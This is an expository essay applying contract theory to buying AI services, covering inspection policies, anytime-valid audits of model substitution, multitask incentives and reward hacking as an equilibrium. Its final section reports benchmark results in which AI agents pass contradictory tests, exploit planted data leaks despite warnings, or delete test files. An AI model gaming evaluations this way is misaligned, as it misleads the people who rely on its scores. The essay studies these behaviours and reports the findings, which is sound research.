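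The client can always improve on such a contract by inspecting less often and paying more, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues prove that the client can get as close as it likes to the result it would get if inspections were free. In practice, the payments would exceed any budget, and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse to depend on them. The client would also have a strong reason to break its promise to inspect, because once the work is done, an inspection costs it 1 and may oblige it to pay 100.

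They therefore consider two restrictions, each of which guarantees that a best contract exists. In one, the client cannot commit to an inspection rate, so it inspects at random only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. In the other, an inspection can lower the provider's pay but never raise it. Random inspection saves much less under either restriction. In their example, a client with a fixed policy spends 6.6 on pay and inspections. It spends 6.315 (4.3% less) if it cannot commit to an inspection rate and 6.375 (3.4% less) if inspections can only lower pay.

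Safety inspections usually follow the rule that an inspection can only cost the provider money. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study an agent that can secretly skip a costly safety step. If the agent is paid T on average, the step costs it κ, the principal inspects with probability β, and skipping the step causes a visible accident with probability α, the agent complies when

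T − κ ≥ (1 − β)(1 − α)·T

The right side is what the agent earns by skipping the step and escaping both the inspection and an accident. If κ is $1 and α is 1%, a principal that never inspects has to pay at least $100. Fallah and Jordan prove that when accidents are rare enough, the agent will not comply even if its contract gives it the whole value of its output.

The formula also shows how pay can replace inspection. Suppose accidents never reveal the omission and the agent's effort is otherwise fixed, so that βT must be at least $1. If an inspection costs $4, the cheapest combination is to inspect half the time and pay $2. If it costs $16, the cheapest is to inspect a quarter of the time and pay $4. Fallah and Jordan find the same pattern in their full model, where the principal pays a share of output. A costlier safety step also raises pay, but it does not always call for more inspections,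 because a better-paid agent has more to lose.

A principal with few inspectors and many agents may ignore the agents that are expensive to inspect. In a case study by Fallah and Jordan, the agents differed only in the cost of inspecting them, and the principal left a substantial share of those that cost more to inspect uninspected. Agents can therefore gain by making themselves hard to inspect, as an AI provider would by keeping its records in an awkward form.

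These inspections reveal part of what the agent did, whereas inspections in adaptive contracts only produce a better score. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) takes the first approach further by letting the principal pay to check which actions the agent took. For an AI service, that could mean using special hardware to verify which model ran.

When the relationship continues, the timing of evaluations also matters. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2018) study firms that want a reputation for quality and a principal that also values the information from inspections. The best policy that keeps firms working hard is to inspect at random among those not inspected recently. A provider that knew the date of its next audit could run a cheap model until shortly before it.

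### Buying evidence until it is strong enough

A client could buy results one at a time and stop when they are clear, instead of choosing between one evaluation and two. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) analyse a principal that can buy as much evidence as it wants at a constant price. The principal keeps a running score, the total of the signals so far minus the total that the wanted effort would produce on average. If the agent has made that effort, the score does not drift up or down.

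For many risk-averse agents, the best plan is to stop when the score reaches either an upper limit h or a lower limit −l. The agent gets a fixed bonus at the upper limit and only its base wage at the lower one. If a unit of evidence costs 1 and adds noise of variance 1, the evidence costs l·h on average. The bonus, measured in utility, has to be

c′(e)·(l + h)/(l·h)

where c′(e) is the cost to the agent of a little more effort. With both limits at distance 1 from zero, the evidence costs 1 and the bonus is 2c′(e). Moving both limits to distance 2 halves the bonus but quadruples the cost of the evidence. A client should therefore widen the limits only while the saving in pay exceeds the additional evaluation cost.

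Georgiadis and Szentes suggest that this explains the single bonuses common in banking and consulting. Their result holds only if the agent is sufficiently risk-averse. Otherwise, the principal can again offer an enormous bonus with a tiny probability and come arbitrarily close to the outcome they would get if effort were visible.

### Clients that can leave at any time

A principal that buys evidence in this way commits to a stopping rule before the agent starts work. Most AI customers do not, since they can cancel a subscription or stop sending requests at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* shows that this freedom can destroy the incentives in otherwise sensible contracts.

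The paper takes its figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports the accuracy and cost of AI agents. On a set of 50 SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at $27.03 per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at $8.05 per task. Suppose a client pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider collects exactly one payment whichever model it runs, so it chooses the model that costs less per success. On average, a success costs $27.03/0.61 = $44.31 with Opus and $8.05/0.50 = $16.10 with Sonnet. The provider therefore runs Sonnet, and raising the payment doesn't change that. In general, if the client leaves after the first success, paying per success fails to get the provider to run the more accurate model whenever that model costs more per success.

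The cheapest contract for a fixed number of tasks pays only if every task succeeds. This contract fails if the client instead leaves after the first failure, because that failure always forfeits the provider's bonus. The provider would spend $69.31 on average running Opus and $16.10 running Sonnet, so it again runs Sonnet.

A contract that works for every fixed length can still fail when the client chooses when to leave. Suppose a good model costs $1 per task and succeeds 75% of the time, while a free one succeeds 25% of the time. With a bonus of $2 for succeeding on a single task, or $4 for succeeding on both of two tasks, the provider earns as much on average with the good model as with the free one. But if the client leaves after the first task when it succeeds and after the second when the first fails, the provider earns an average of 25 cents with the good model and 50 cents with the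 free one.

### Paying on the likelihood ratio

The remedy is to base payment on how well the whole record of results fits each model. With p and q the success rates of the good and cheap models, the likelihood ratio of the record is

M = (q/p)^(successes) × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(failures)

M starts at 1. With Opus and Sonnet, each success multiplies M by 0.82 and each failure multiplies it by 1.28. The client pays the provider a fixed amount B if M is at most 1 when it leaves, and nothing otherwise. For this pair, that means at least 55.5% of the tasks must have succeeded.

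The paper proves that no contract with a smaller maximum payment deters the cheap model under every permitted exit rule. For any one exit rule, the formula for fixed-length contracts gives the smallest B, with the total variation distance now measured between the two models' records. The client has to use the largest of these values across all permitted exit rules. The table gives the smallest B for four exit rules.

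| Client leaves | Provider earns B if | Extra cost of Opus | Gap in chance of payment | Smallest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | It succeeds | $18.98 | 11.0 points | $173 |
| After the first success | The first task succeeds | $28.21 | 11.0 points | $256 |
| After the first failure | The first two tasks succeed | $53.21 | 12.2 points | $436 |
| After 25 tasks | At least 14 succeed | $474.50 | 42.0 points | $1,129 |

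A contract for up to 25 tasks therefore needs a B of at least $1,129. A client that left after one successful task would owe the full amount for work that cost the provider $27.03. The contract minimises the largest payment rather than the average, and these aims lead to different contracts once the client can leave early. The paper suggests that refunds or discounts could spread the payment over time, but a client that expects to leave soon would still find the terms unattractive.

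The rule also denies payment to some honest providers. After 25 tasks, a provider that had always run Opus would miss the payment 23% of the time. The client can be more lenient by paying whenever M is at most 1/α, for some α below 1. An honest provider then loses its payment with probability at most α, no matter when the client leaves. At α = 5%, the client pays unless the record is more than 20 times as likely under Sonnet as under Opus. Because this leniency also makes a cheating provider more likely to be paid, B has to rise.

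### Evidence that stays valid whenever the client stops

The guarantee for honest providers comes from the theory of e-values, a way of measuring evidence that resembles betting. It is as if an auditor started with $1 and bet, at fair odds, that the provider is not running Opus, with M as its wealth after each task. If the provider is honest, the auditor's expected wealth stays at $1, because 0.61 × 0.82 + 0.39 × 1.28 = 1. The chance that its wealth ever exceeds $20 is then at most 5%. An ordinary significance test gives no such protection to a provider whose client checks the results after each task and stops when they look bad. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that e-values control false alarms under any unknown sampling scheme, even in small samples.

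The auditor need not know how often the cheap model succeeds. If the provider promises an average score of s₀, the auditor can multiply its wealth after each score s by

1 + λ·(s₀ − s)

where λ is the stake, chosen before the score arrives and small enough that wealth never becomes negative. A provider that keeps its promise has the same protection as before. With s₀ = 0.61 and a stake of 0.46, the multipliers are again 0.82 for a success and 1.28 for a failure. But the client still needs to know both models' success rates and costs to set B.

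*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* tests these ideas on the leaderboard data. For Opus and Sonnet contracts of 25 to 200 tasks, it compares the required payment with the payment that would suffice if both sides knew the exit date. The markup is higher for longer or more lenient contracts. With 25 tasks, the betting version costs the same as the likelihood-ratio contract at a stake of 0.46 and only slightly more at nearby stakes, so a rough guess at the cheap model's success rate may be enough.

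The theorem covers only two choices of model, so the paper also checks whether one contract can deter the provider from using several others. A contract designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both in high-reasoning mode, also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard. Other contracts may not do this. In an invented example, the contract failed to deter the use of some models that were both worse and more expensive than the one it targeted. For the two Sonnets, even pay per success would give the provider no reason to switch to the older model if the client left after its first success, because the newer model costs $12.89 per success and the older one $14.41.

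All of these results are calculated from published accuracies and costs, and no provider or client made any real choices. The accuracies are also uncertain. The 11-point gap between Opus and Sonnet on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points if the two models' results are independent.

A gap of 11 points also takes a long time to confirm. If the provider runs Sonnet, M grows by about 2.5% per task on average, so reaching 20 takes roughly 120 tasks. An auditor can be faster if it examines the text of the answers instead of their quality. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a betting audit of services that secretly mix in another model, tested at a mixing rate of 30%. The audit stopped after an average of about 28 queries when the substitute was a different size of the same model and about 68 when it was a distinct model, and it detected both more than 99% of the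 time. When only the model's temperature setting changed, the audit flagged fewer than 1% of cases within its limit of 200 queries. For a difference that small, an auditor needs a spending limit as well as an evidence threshold, because it may never reach the threshold.

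## What happens when the signal covers only part of the work?

An audit can confirm that a provider ran the promised model without showing that the provider did the whole job well. Unit tests show whether code works, but usually not whether it is secure or easy for another programmer to change. A buyer that pays for passed tests rewards one part of the job, and the provider decides how much effort to put into the rest.

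Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard model of this problem. Their example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect creative thinking and communication skills, and that a fixed salary would be better than any bonus for scores. This objection cannot arise in a model with only one kind of effort, where a bonus that raises effort can harm the principal only by costing too much.

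### How a reward for one task affects another

Suppose the agent, a provider that writes code, divides its effort between tested quality, e₁, and maintainability, e₂. One more unit of each is worth v₁ and v₂ to the buyer. The tests measure only e₁, with noise variance σ², and r is the provider's risk aversion as before. The best bonus per unit of tested quality is then

b = (v₁ − v₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

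C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on that task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. When C₁₂ is zero, the formula gives the bonus from the single-task model. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and each extra unit of tested quality displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of maintainability. The buyer has to subtract the value of that lost maintainability from the value of the extra tested quality when setting the bonus. If clear code makes the tests easier to pass, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

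The formula applies only if the provider puts some effort into maintainability without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. A provider might have a commercial reason, such as its reputation. The following cost function includes a private benefit of 1 for each unit of effort:

C = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 + e₁·e₂/2 − e₁ − e₂

If the tests have no noise, the provider chooses e₁ = (0.5 + b)/0.75 and e₂ = 1 − e₁/2. The table shows the surplus (the value of the work minus the provider's cost) when a unit of tested quality is worth 1.

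| Bonus | Tested quality | Maintainability | Surplus if maintainability is worth 1 | Surplus if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the two qualities are equally valuable, a bonus of 1 triples tested quality but leaves the surplus the same as with no bonus. The best bonus in that case is half of what tested quality is worth. If maintainability is worth twice as much as tested quality, any positive bonus lowers the surplus, even though the tests are perfectly accurate and the provider responds strongly to them.

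The conflict is sharpest when the provider's cost depends only on its total effort, so time spent on one task is time taken from the other. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage, even if the provider is indifferent to risk. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to observe. The homeowner cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a contractor in a hurry would neglect both. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality.

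Holmström points out that when two tasks compete completely for the agent's effort, the agent works on both only if their bonuses are equal. A buyer who wants both done therefore can't reward the first task strongly when the second is measured poorly, because the noise in the second measure limits both bonuses.

### Protecting the work that nobody measures

The buyer can divide the job between agents. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design, the best arrangement gives the easily measured tasks to one agent with strong rewards and the others to a second agent with weak ones. A software buyer could pay one provider for passed tests and pay another a fixed fee to look for security flaws. Maintainability is harder to separate, because much of it depends on choices made while writing the code.

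An employer that cannot measure performance well can also use rules in place of rewards, by forbidding activities that compete for the worker's time. In the model, the strictest limits are optimal where performance is hardest to measure. A buyer of AI services could similarly require certain security checks in every job, provided it can verify that they took place.

Another remedy is to make the agent bear the long-run consequences of its work. Holmstrom and Milgrom use fast-food chains as an example. Franchisees keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives based on sales or profit. The restaurants are otherwise much alike, but a franchisee also owns the long-run value of the business and so has a reason to protect it. A provider that agreed to maintain its own code for a fixed price would be in a similar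 position. The model implies that such a provider should also receive strong rewards for current output, or it may spend too much of its effort on the future.

The principal may also be able to choose an agent with different preferences. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider companies that pursue both profit and social impact, where profit is easier to measure. They show that appointing a manager biased towards impact may be optimal, because the company can then reward profit strongly without distorting how the manager allocates resources. A developer could similarly train a coding agent to favour maintainable code before rewarding it for passing tests.

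### Congruity and precision

Congruity is how closely the effort a measure rewards matches the effort the principal values. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie introduced the term to this literature in 1994, two years after George Baker had analysed measures that reflect the principal's objective imperfectly. Suppose the work is worth v₁·e₁ + v₂·e₂ to the principal, and the signal is

s = m₁·e₁ + m₂·e₂ + noise

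The measure is perfectly congruent if its sensitivities are proportional to the values, so that m₁/m₂ = v₁/v₂. Researchers have proposed several ways to score less congruent measures, but Schnedler (2006) notes in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off between Insurance and Well-Allocated Effort* that perfect congruence is the same under all of them.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two separate properties, its distortion and its risk. A simple case shows why both are needed. If each task costs the agent e²/2 and the contract is linear, the best contract based on s produces a surplus of

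½(v₁² + v₂²) × cos²θ × 1/(1 + r·σ²/(m₁² + m₂²))

The term ½(v₁² + v₂²) is the surplus with visible effort. Here θ is the angle between the values (v₁, v₂) and the sensitivities (m₁, m₂), so cos²θ is 1 for a congruent measure and 0 for one that rewards nothing the principal wants. The last term is the loss from noise and has the same form as in the single-task model. Making a measure more precise reduces this loss but does not change cos²θ.

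Suppose both tasks are worth 1, so that the largest possible surplus is 1, and r = 1.

| What the signal measures | Noise variance | Congruity, cos²θ | Noise term | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task one only | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both tasks equally | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both tasks equally | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Task one fully, task two at half weight | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

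A noiseless measure of task one leads the agent to put the ideal effort into that task and none into task two, so it never yields more than 0.5. A noisy measure of both tasks yields 1/(1 + r·σ²/2), which is larger whenever r·σ² is below 2, so the noisier measure can be the better choice. Unit tests and human review differ in roughly this way. Tests are narrow but fairly repeatable, while reviewers can judge security and maintainability but are often inconsistent.

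How much noise the buyer should tolerate depends on how well the provider can bear risk. For a large provider that is indifferent to risk and can accept fines, r is zero, and the broad measure is better however noisy it is. A small contractor may need so much extra pay to accept the risk of an erratic review that the buyer does better with tests alone.

The buyer can also pay for results on both the tests and the review. Suppose the tests measure e₁ exactly, and the review measures e₁ + e₂ with noise variance σ². The best contract pays 1/(1 + r·σ²) per point of the review and provides the rest of task one's reward through the tests. The surplus is 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + r·σ²). For r·σ² = 1, this is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the review alone and 0.5 for the tests alone. The review is the only source of incentives for task two, so it would get no weight if maintainability were worthless. The weight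 on a signal therefore depends on how much the buyer values what it measures, which was not true with a single kind of effort.

A measure can also lack congruity by rewarding effort that the principal doesn't value. In an example from Holmström, the principal values only e₁, but the signal is e₁ + e₂, without noise. A judge that gives points for both correctness and length would produce such a signal. If each type of effort costs e²/2 and the provider is paid the full value of 1 per point, it chooses one unit of each. The useful effort is worth 1, but the two efforts together cost 1, so no surplus remains. The best bonus is 0.5 per point, which yields a surplus of 0.25 out of a possible 0.5.

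However, Schnedler proves that, among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, a congruent one is reliably the best only if the tasks are equally costly and do not affect each other's cost. Suppose both tasks are worth 1, but effort costs 2e₁² on the first and e₂²/2 on the second. Let r = 1, and compare measures whose squared sensitivities add up to their noise variance. The congruent measure produces a surplus of 0.240. A measure that gives the first task only 40% of the second task's weight produces 0.275.

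The distorted measure is better because the agent responds more to rewards for tasks it finds easier, so each unit of risk induces more work. Without noise, the congruent measure is best again. Schnedler concludes that to choose the best measure, the buyer needs to know how hard the agent finds each task, and the agent probably keeps that information to itself.

### A distortion index for AI systems

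*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to a developer and an AI system, with the AI system as the agent. The system divides a fixed budget of computation among N qualities of its output, such as accuracy, clarity and security, but the evaluator measures only K of them. One more unit of quality i is worth vᵢ to the developer, and the evaluator gives each quality it measures a reward weight aᵢ.

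They assume that the system behaves as if it gave weight λ to the evaluator's score and 1 − λ to the developer's real objective. They call λ the alignment gap and propose to estimate it by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. The distortion index of a quality is the weight that the system's behaviour gives it, divided by the weight it deserves:

Dᵢ = λ·aᵢ/vᵢ + (1 − λ) if the evaluator measures quality i

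Dᵢ = 1 − λ if it does not

Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index. Wang and Huang prove that, because the budget is fixed, each unmeasured quality receives less effort than it should, as long as every quality gets some. The result holds for any positive λ and any training method that makes the system respond to its score. They therefore argue that reward hacking is a structural result of incomplete evaluation, which developers cannot fix one case at a time.

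The index is most useful for predicting where problems will appear. A developer can often compute a reward model's weights directly, or estimate them by altering outputs and seeing how the score changes, and can ask experts about the values. If human raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, the reward will overweight satisfaction relative to accuracy. The index then predicts sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers already knew about sycophancy, so this prediction is weak evidence for the index. Wang and Huang leave controlled experiments to future work.

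Because effort is limited, whether a measured quality gets too much or too little of it depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. Their rule that a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1 therefore needs correcting. Take two equally valuable qualities whose output grows with the square root of effort, with λ = 0.5. If the evaluator measures only one and gives it a reward weight of 0.8, its index is 0.9 and the other's is 0.5. The measured quality then receives 76% of the effort, more than the ideal 50%, even though its index is below 1.

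The model also leaves out noise. The evaluator reports without error on the qualities it covers, and the system bears no risk, so the model cannot be used to compare a narrow, exact test with a broad, noisy review. It is closer to Holmström's example of a misaligned measure than to the full 1991 model.

### Does the distortion grow with the number of tools?

Wang and Huang also claim that the problem becomes worse, without limit, as AI systems gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the system used it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one was suitable as input for the other. With T tools, and a fraction α of the pairs interacting, the number of qualities is at least

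T + α·T(T − 1)/2

If one pair of tools in ten interacts, and each tool and each interacting pair counts as one quality, ten tools have 14.5 qualities and a hundred have 595. An evaluator with one check per tool could cover at most 69% of the qualities for ten tools and 17% for a hundred. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero as tools are added.

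This part of the argument follows from the assumptions, but the further claim that distortion rises steadily as coverage falls does not. The proof supports that claim with an earlier proposition, which shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete.

A simple case shows that the loss can shrink instead. Let output again grow with the square root of effort, let all qualities be equally valuable, and give each measured one a reward weight equal to its value of 1, with λ = 0.5. The system then puts four times as much effort into a measured quality as into an unmeasured one. If the evaluator covers a share k of the qualities, the developer loses a fraction

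1 − (1 + k)/√(1 + 3k)

of the best possible value. With one measured quality out of two, the loss is 5.1%. With one out of a hundred, it is 0.5%. The loss never exceeds 5.7%, which it reaches when the evaluator covers a third of the qualities, and it is zero when the evaluator covers everything or nothing. An evaluator that measures one quality out of a hundred can draw excess effort only to that one, and the system still divides the remainder correctly among the other 99.

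The result changes if the reward grows with the task. Suppose the evaluator still measures only one quality but gives it a reward weight of N, the combined value of all the qualities.

| Number of qualities | Loss with a reward weight of 1 | Loss with a reward weight of N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 80.3% |

A coding agent whose entire reward depends on one set of tests is probably closer to the last column. Wang and Huang may therefore be right that agents with many tools are at greater risk, but the danger comes from strongly rewarding a narrow measure, not from low coverage alone.

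Nothing else in their paper fills the gap in the proof. To the objection that one overall score could assess a whole run, they reply that it gives the system only one dimension of feedback and so leaves almost everything uncontrolled. But one score is enough if it is congruent. In the earlier example with two tasks, a noiseless score of e₁ + e₂ secured the whole surplus. It is hard, though, to build an overall score that weights every quality correctly. They also acknowledge that effort on a measured quality may improve an unmeasured one, which would reduce the distortion.

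### What reviews of coding agents show

METR's review of AI-written patches is the clearest evidence described so far that tests miss qualities software maintainers want. A buyer who paid for each passed test would have paid for many patches the maintainers would have rejected.

This shows that the tests don't cover all of the work, but not that rewarding them drew effort away from the rest. The agents may have been unable to write better code. The multitask model makes the more specific prediction that a stronger reward for passing tests lowers the code's other qualities when they compete with the tests for effort. METR's comparison of older and newer AI models does not settle whether this happened. The gap it found between the two trends was uncertain. Approval also rose, whereas a shift of effort alone would have lowered it, but newer models are more capable and could have improved on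 both measures even if effort had shifted.

Wang and Huang propose testing their claim about tools directly by giving the same base model tool sets of different sizes and measuring qualities that its evaluator ignores. A similar experiment could keep the tools fixed and vary the weight on passing tests, while separate reviewers assess security and maintainability. If those qualities fell as the weight on tests rose, competition for effort would explain the drop better than a lack of ability would.

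## What happens when the agent can influence the signal itself?

A reward for passing tests can also lead a provider to raise its score without improving any part of the work. Suppose the provider in the running example can tune the cheap model's output to evaluator A's tests. Tuning costs $0.20 per task, and tuned work passes A 90% of the time. As before, the good model costs $1 more than the cheap one and passes 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the cheap model's untuned work.

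No payment based on A can now induce the provider to run the good model. Let b be the amount by which pay for a pass exceeds pay for a failure. The provider prefers the good model to tuned output only if

0.8·b − 1 ≥ 0.9·b − 0.2

which means that b can be at most −8. But it prefers the good model to ordinary cheap work only if b is at least 5. Larger bonuses, deposits and fines all fail, because tuned work costs less than good work and passes more often. Under the $5 bonus that used to be enough, the provider earns $3 per task with the good model and $4.30 with tuned output, so the buyer ends up paying $4.50 for the cheap model's work.

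Evaluator B still works if tuning to A's tests does not help much on B's. The table shows the payments the buyer needs to make, depending on how often tuned work passes B. The good model passes B 70% of the time, and ordinary cheap work passes 30% of the time.

| Tuned work passes B | Bonus for a pass on B | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 38% | $2.50 | $1.75 |
| 50% | $4.00 | $2.80 |
| 60% | $8.00 | $5.60 |
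| 70% or more | No bonus works | |

B ranks above A in Blackwell's order when the provider cannot tune its work, but neither ranks above the other when it can. If tuned work passes B 30% of the time, A distinguishes it from ordinary cheap work and B does not, yet only B can induce the provider to run the good model. Informativeness always depends on the list of actions considered, so a buyer that leaves one out may choose an evaluator that cannot induce the work it wants.

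A is still somewhat useful when combined with B. If their errors are independent, a bonus for passing both costs the buyer an average of $1.54 per task, compared with $1.75 using B alone. The bonus for passing both cost $1.47 before tuning was possible.

A pilot study would probably not reveal the problem. If no money depends on A during the pilot, the provider has no reason to tune, and the buyer correctly measures pass rates of 80% and 60%. Once the buyer starts paying for passes, the rate rises to 90%, which looks like success. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The buyer could discover the change by running B on some of the work, since only 30% of it would pass.

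### Agents that can shape every result

Tuning adds one action to the provider's list. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) goes much further and lets the agent choose any probability distribution over its possible outputs, where better distributions take more effort.

In their simplest example, work either succeeds or fails, and the agent chooses the probability of success p at a cost c(p). A risk-neutral agent that earns a bonus w for success raises p until the next increase costs as much as it brings in, so the principal must set

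w = c′(p)

If the agent's cost c(p) of succeeding with probability p is $2p², the bonus must equal the marginal cost, $4p. A 50% chance of success therefore requires a bonus of $2, and a 75% chance requires $3. The bonus doesn't depend on a likelihood ratio. With many possible outputs, the agent's utility from the pay for each output must equal the marginal cost of making that output more likely, plus a constant. Otherwise, the agent could gain by shifting a little probability from one output to another. These conditions determine the whole contract except for the constant, so the principal can't choose to pay more for results that are better evidence of effort.

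When the agent can influence the signal, pay must rise with output. In the earlier example of hard and easy batches, the best contract paid more for a score of 55 than for 79, so a provider that could shape its results would deliver 55.

An agent's control over results also changes when a second measure is worth adding. Under Holmstrom's principle, a measure is worth adding if it contains further information about effort. But if the agent can shape the outcome and every measure of it together, a measure is worth adding only if it contains further information about the outcome the principal values. If the contract can depend on that outcome directly, other measures have no value. Suppose a buyer cares whether software fails in its first year and can wait a year to pay. A bonus for a long log of checks would then encourage the provider to run checks that prevent no failures. If the buyer has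 to pay sooner, the log is useful to the extent that it predicts failures.

Knowing which part had failed was still valuable in the repairman example because the repairman could not influence the other part. For the same reason, a record of outages at outside services remains worth using, even if the provider controls everything else in the log. Georgiadis and colleagues also assume that costs change smoothly, so their condition applies when an agent can adjust its results in small steps, but not when a provider can only choose which of three models to run.

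### Agents that choose the measure

Some agents help to choose the measure, so they have no need to tamper with it. An AI company decides which benchmark results to publish, and a provider may propose the acceptance tests for its own work. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2022) analyses an agent that selects the signal before the principal offers a contract based on it.

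Suppose a successful job is worth $10 to the buyer. Careful work costs the provider $1 and always succeeds, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds half the time. If the buyer can see whether the job succeeded, a bonus of $2 is enough to get careful work. The buyer keeps $8 and the provider earns $1.

Now suppose the provider chooses an evaluator that passes every successful job and 60% of failed ones. Careless work passes 80% of the time, so the bonus has to be $1/0.2 = $5. The provider earns $4, and the buyer keeps $5, the same as it would get from careless work with no bonus. The provider would not want a laxer evaluator, because the buyer would then stop paying for careful work.

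The provider still works carefully, and the two sides still gain $9 between them. Mahzoon and colleagues prove that the agent never needs a signal with more than two values, and they identify conditions under which it can take all the surplus from its effort while still choosing the efficient amount. The agent's choice of signal can even increase the total surplus. In one of their examples, a principal that can observe output directly asks for medium effort, and it gets 1.25 while the agent gets 0.05. With the agent's signal, the principal asks for high effort and gets 0.80, while the agent gets 0.55. The agent has this power only when the principal has no other evidence. In the $10 job, a buyer that could check success for itself would again need to pay a bonus of only $2.

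Providers also know things about the difficulty of their work that a buyer might not think to measure. Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, ask when an agent would volunteer such a metric. In their model, the agent learns the cost of each task before deciding whether to accept the offered price. The principal can verify the metric once it knows the metric exists, so the agent cannot lie about individual values.

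Suppose each task is worth $11 to the buyer and costs the provider $2, $4, $8 or $9 with equal probability. A buyer that knows only these odds gains the most by offering $4 for every task, and the provider accepts only those that cost it $2 or $4. The table compares this with what happens if the provider discloses a metric. Gains are averages per task offered.

| What the provider discloses | Prices | Buyer's gain | Provider's gain |
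|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 | $3.50 | $0.50 |
| Which tasks cost $2 | $2 for those, $4 for others | $4.00 | $0 |
| Which tasks cost $8 or $9 | $9 for those, $4 for others | $4.50 | $0.75 |
| The same, with one cheap task in five also marked as costly | $9 for marked tasks, $4 for others | $4.00 | $1.25 |

The provider gains by revealing which tasks are hard and loses by revealing which are easy. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that an agent may prefer to reveal a noisy version of a metric, which can leave both sides better off than if it had revealed nothing, as in the last row. They illustrate the theory with pricing data from Uber and Lyft. A seller of coding agents might similarly volunteer a measure of how tangled a customer's code is but withhold one that identifies trivial requests, so the metrics a provider suggests can be a biased selection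 even when they are accurate and useful.

### How often do AI agents exploit their tests?

The theory assumes that an agent will get a good score in whatever way takes the least effort. Several experiments examine whether AI models do this when told to get a high score or make a test pass. The model is the agent in these experiments, and no one is paid.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the unit tests of existing coding problems so that they contradicted the written specification. It told models to follow the specification and to stop if the tests conflicted with it, so any pass meant that a model had broken its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of repair tasks from real software projects with one altered test result and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained programming problems with one altered result. More capable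 models generally exploited the tests more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one.

These rates do not show how often a model exploits a test that it could pass honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this, because its shortcuts are optional. Seven agents worked on three prediction tasks, each with a public test set and a hidden one. A planted flaw let an agent raise its public score in a way that would not work on the hidden data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it.

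Two judge models classified 57.1% of the runs as exploiting the flaw, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in some runs. Among its other runs, the rate was 46.8%. On the two tasks that required predicting a number, the typical difference between public and hidden error was 1.005 in the runs judged exploitative and 0.012 in the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their verdicts, but a third judge from a different model family flagged a similar share of runs, 59.5%.

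Half of the runs asked only for the best public score, so an agent that used the flaw in those runs was arguably following instructions. It is more telling that agents used the flaw in 54.0% of the runs whose instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts. Six of the seven agents were also aware of what they were doing, since they mentioned the shortcut or questioned their own method in the large majority of their runs that both judges flagged.

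Rates are much lower in some other benchmarks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cut corners and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that three commercial coding agents modified or deleted test files in at most 3.4% of 145 clearly specified problems, with no significant trend in exploitation over time. Exploitation was far more common on ambiguous problems.

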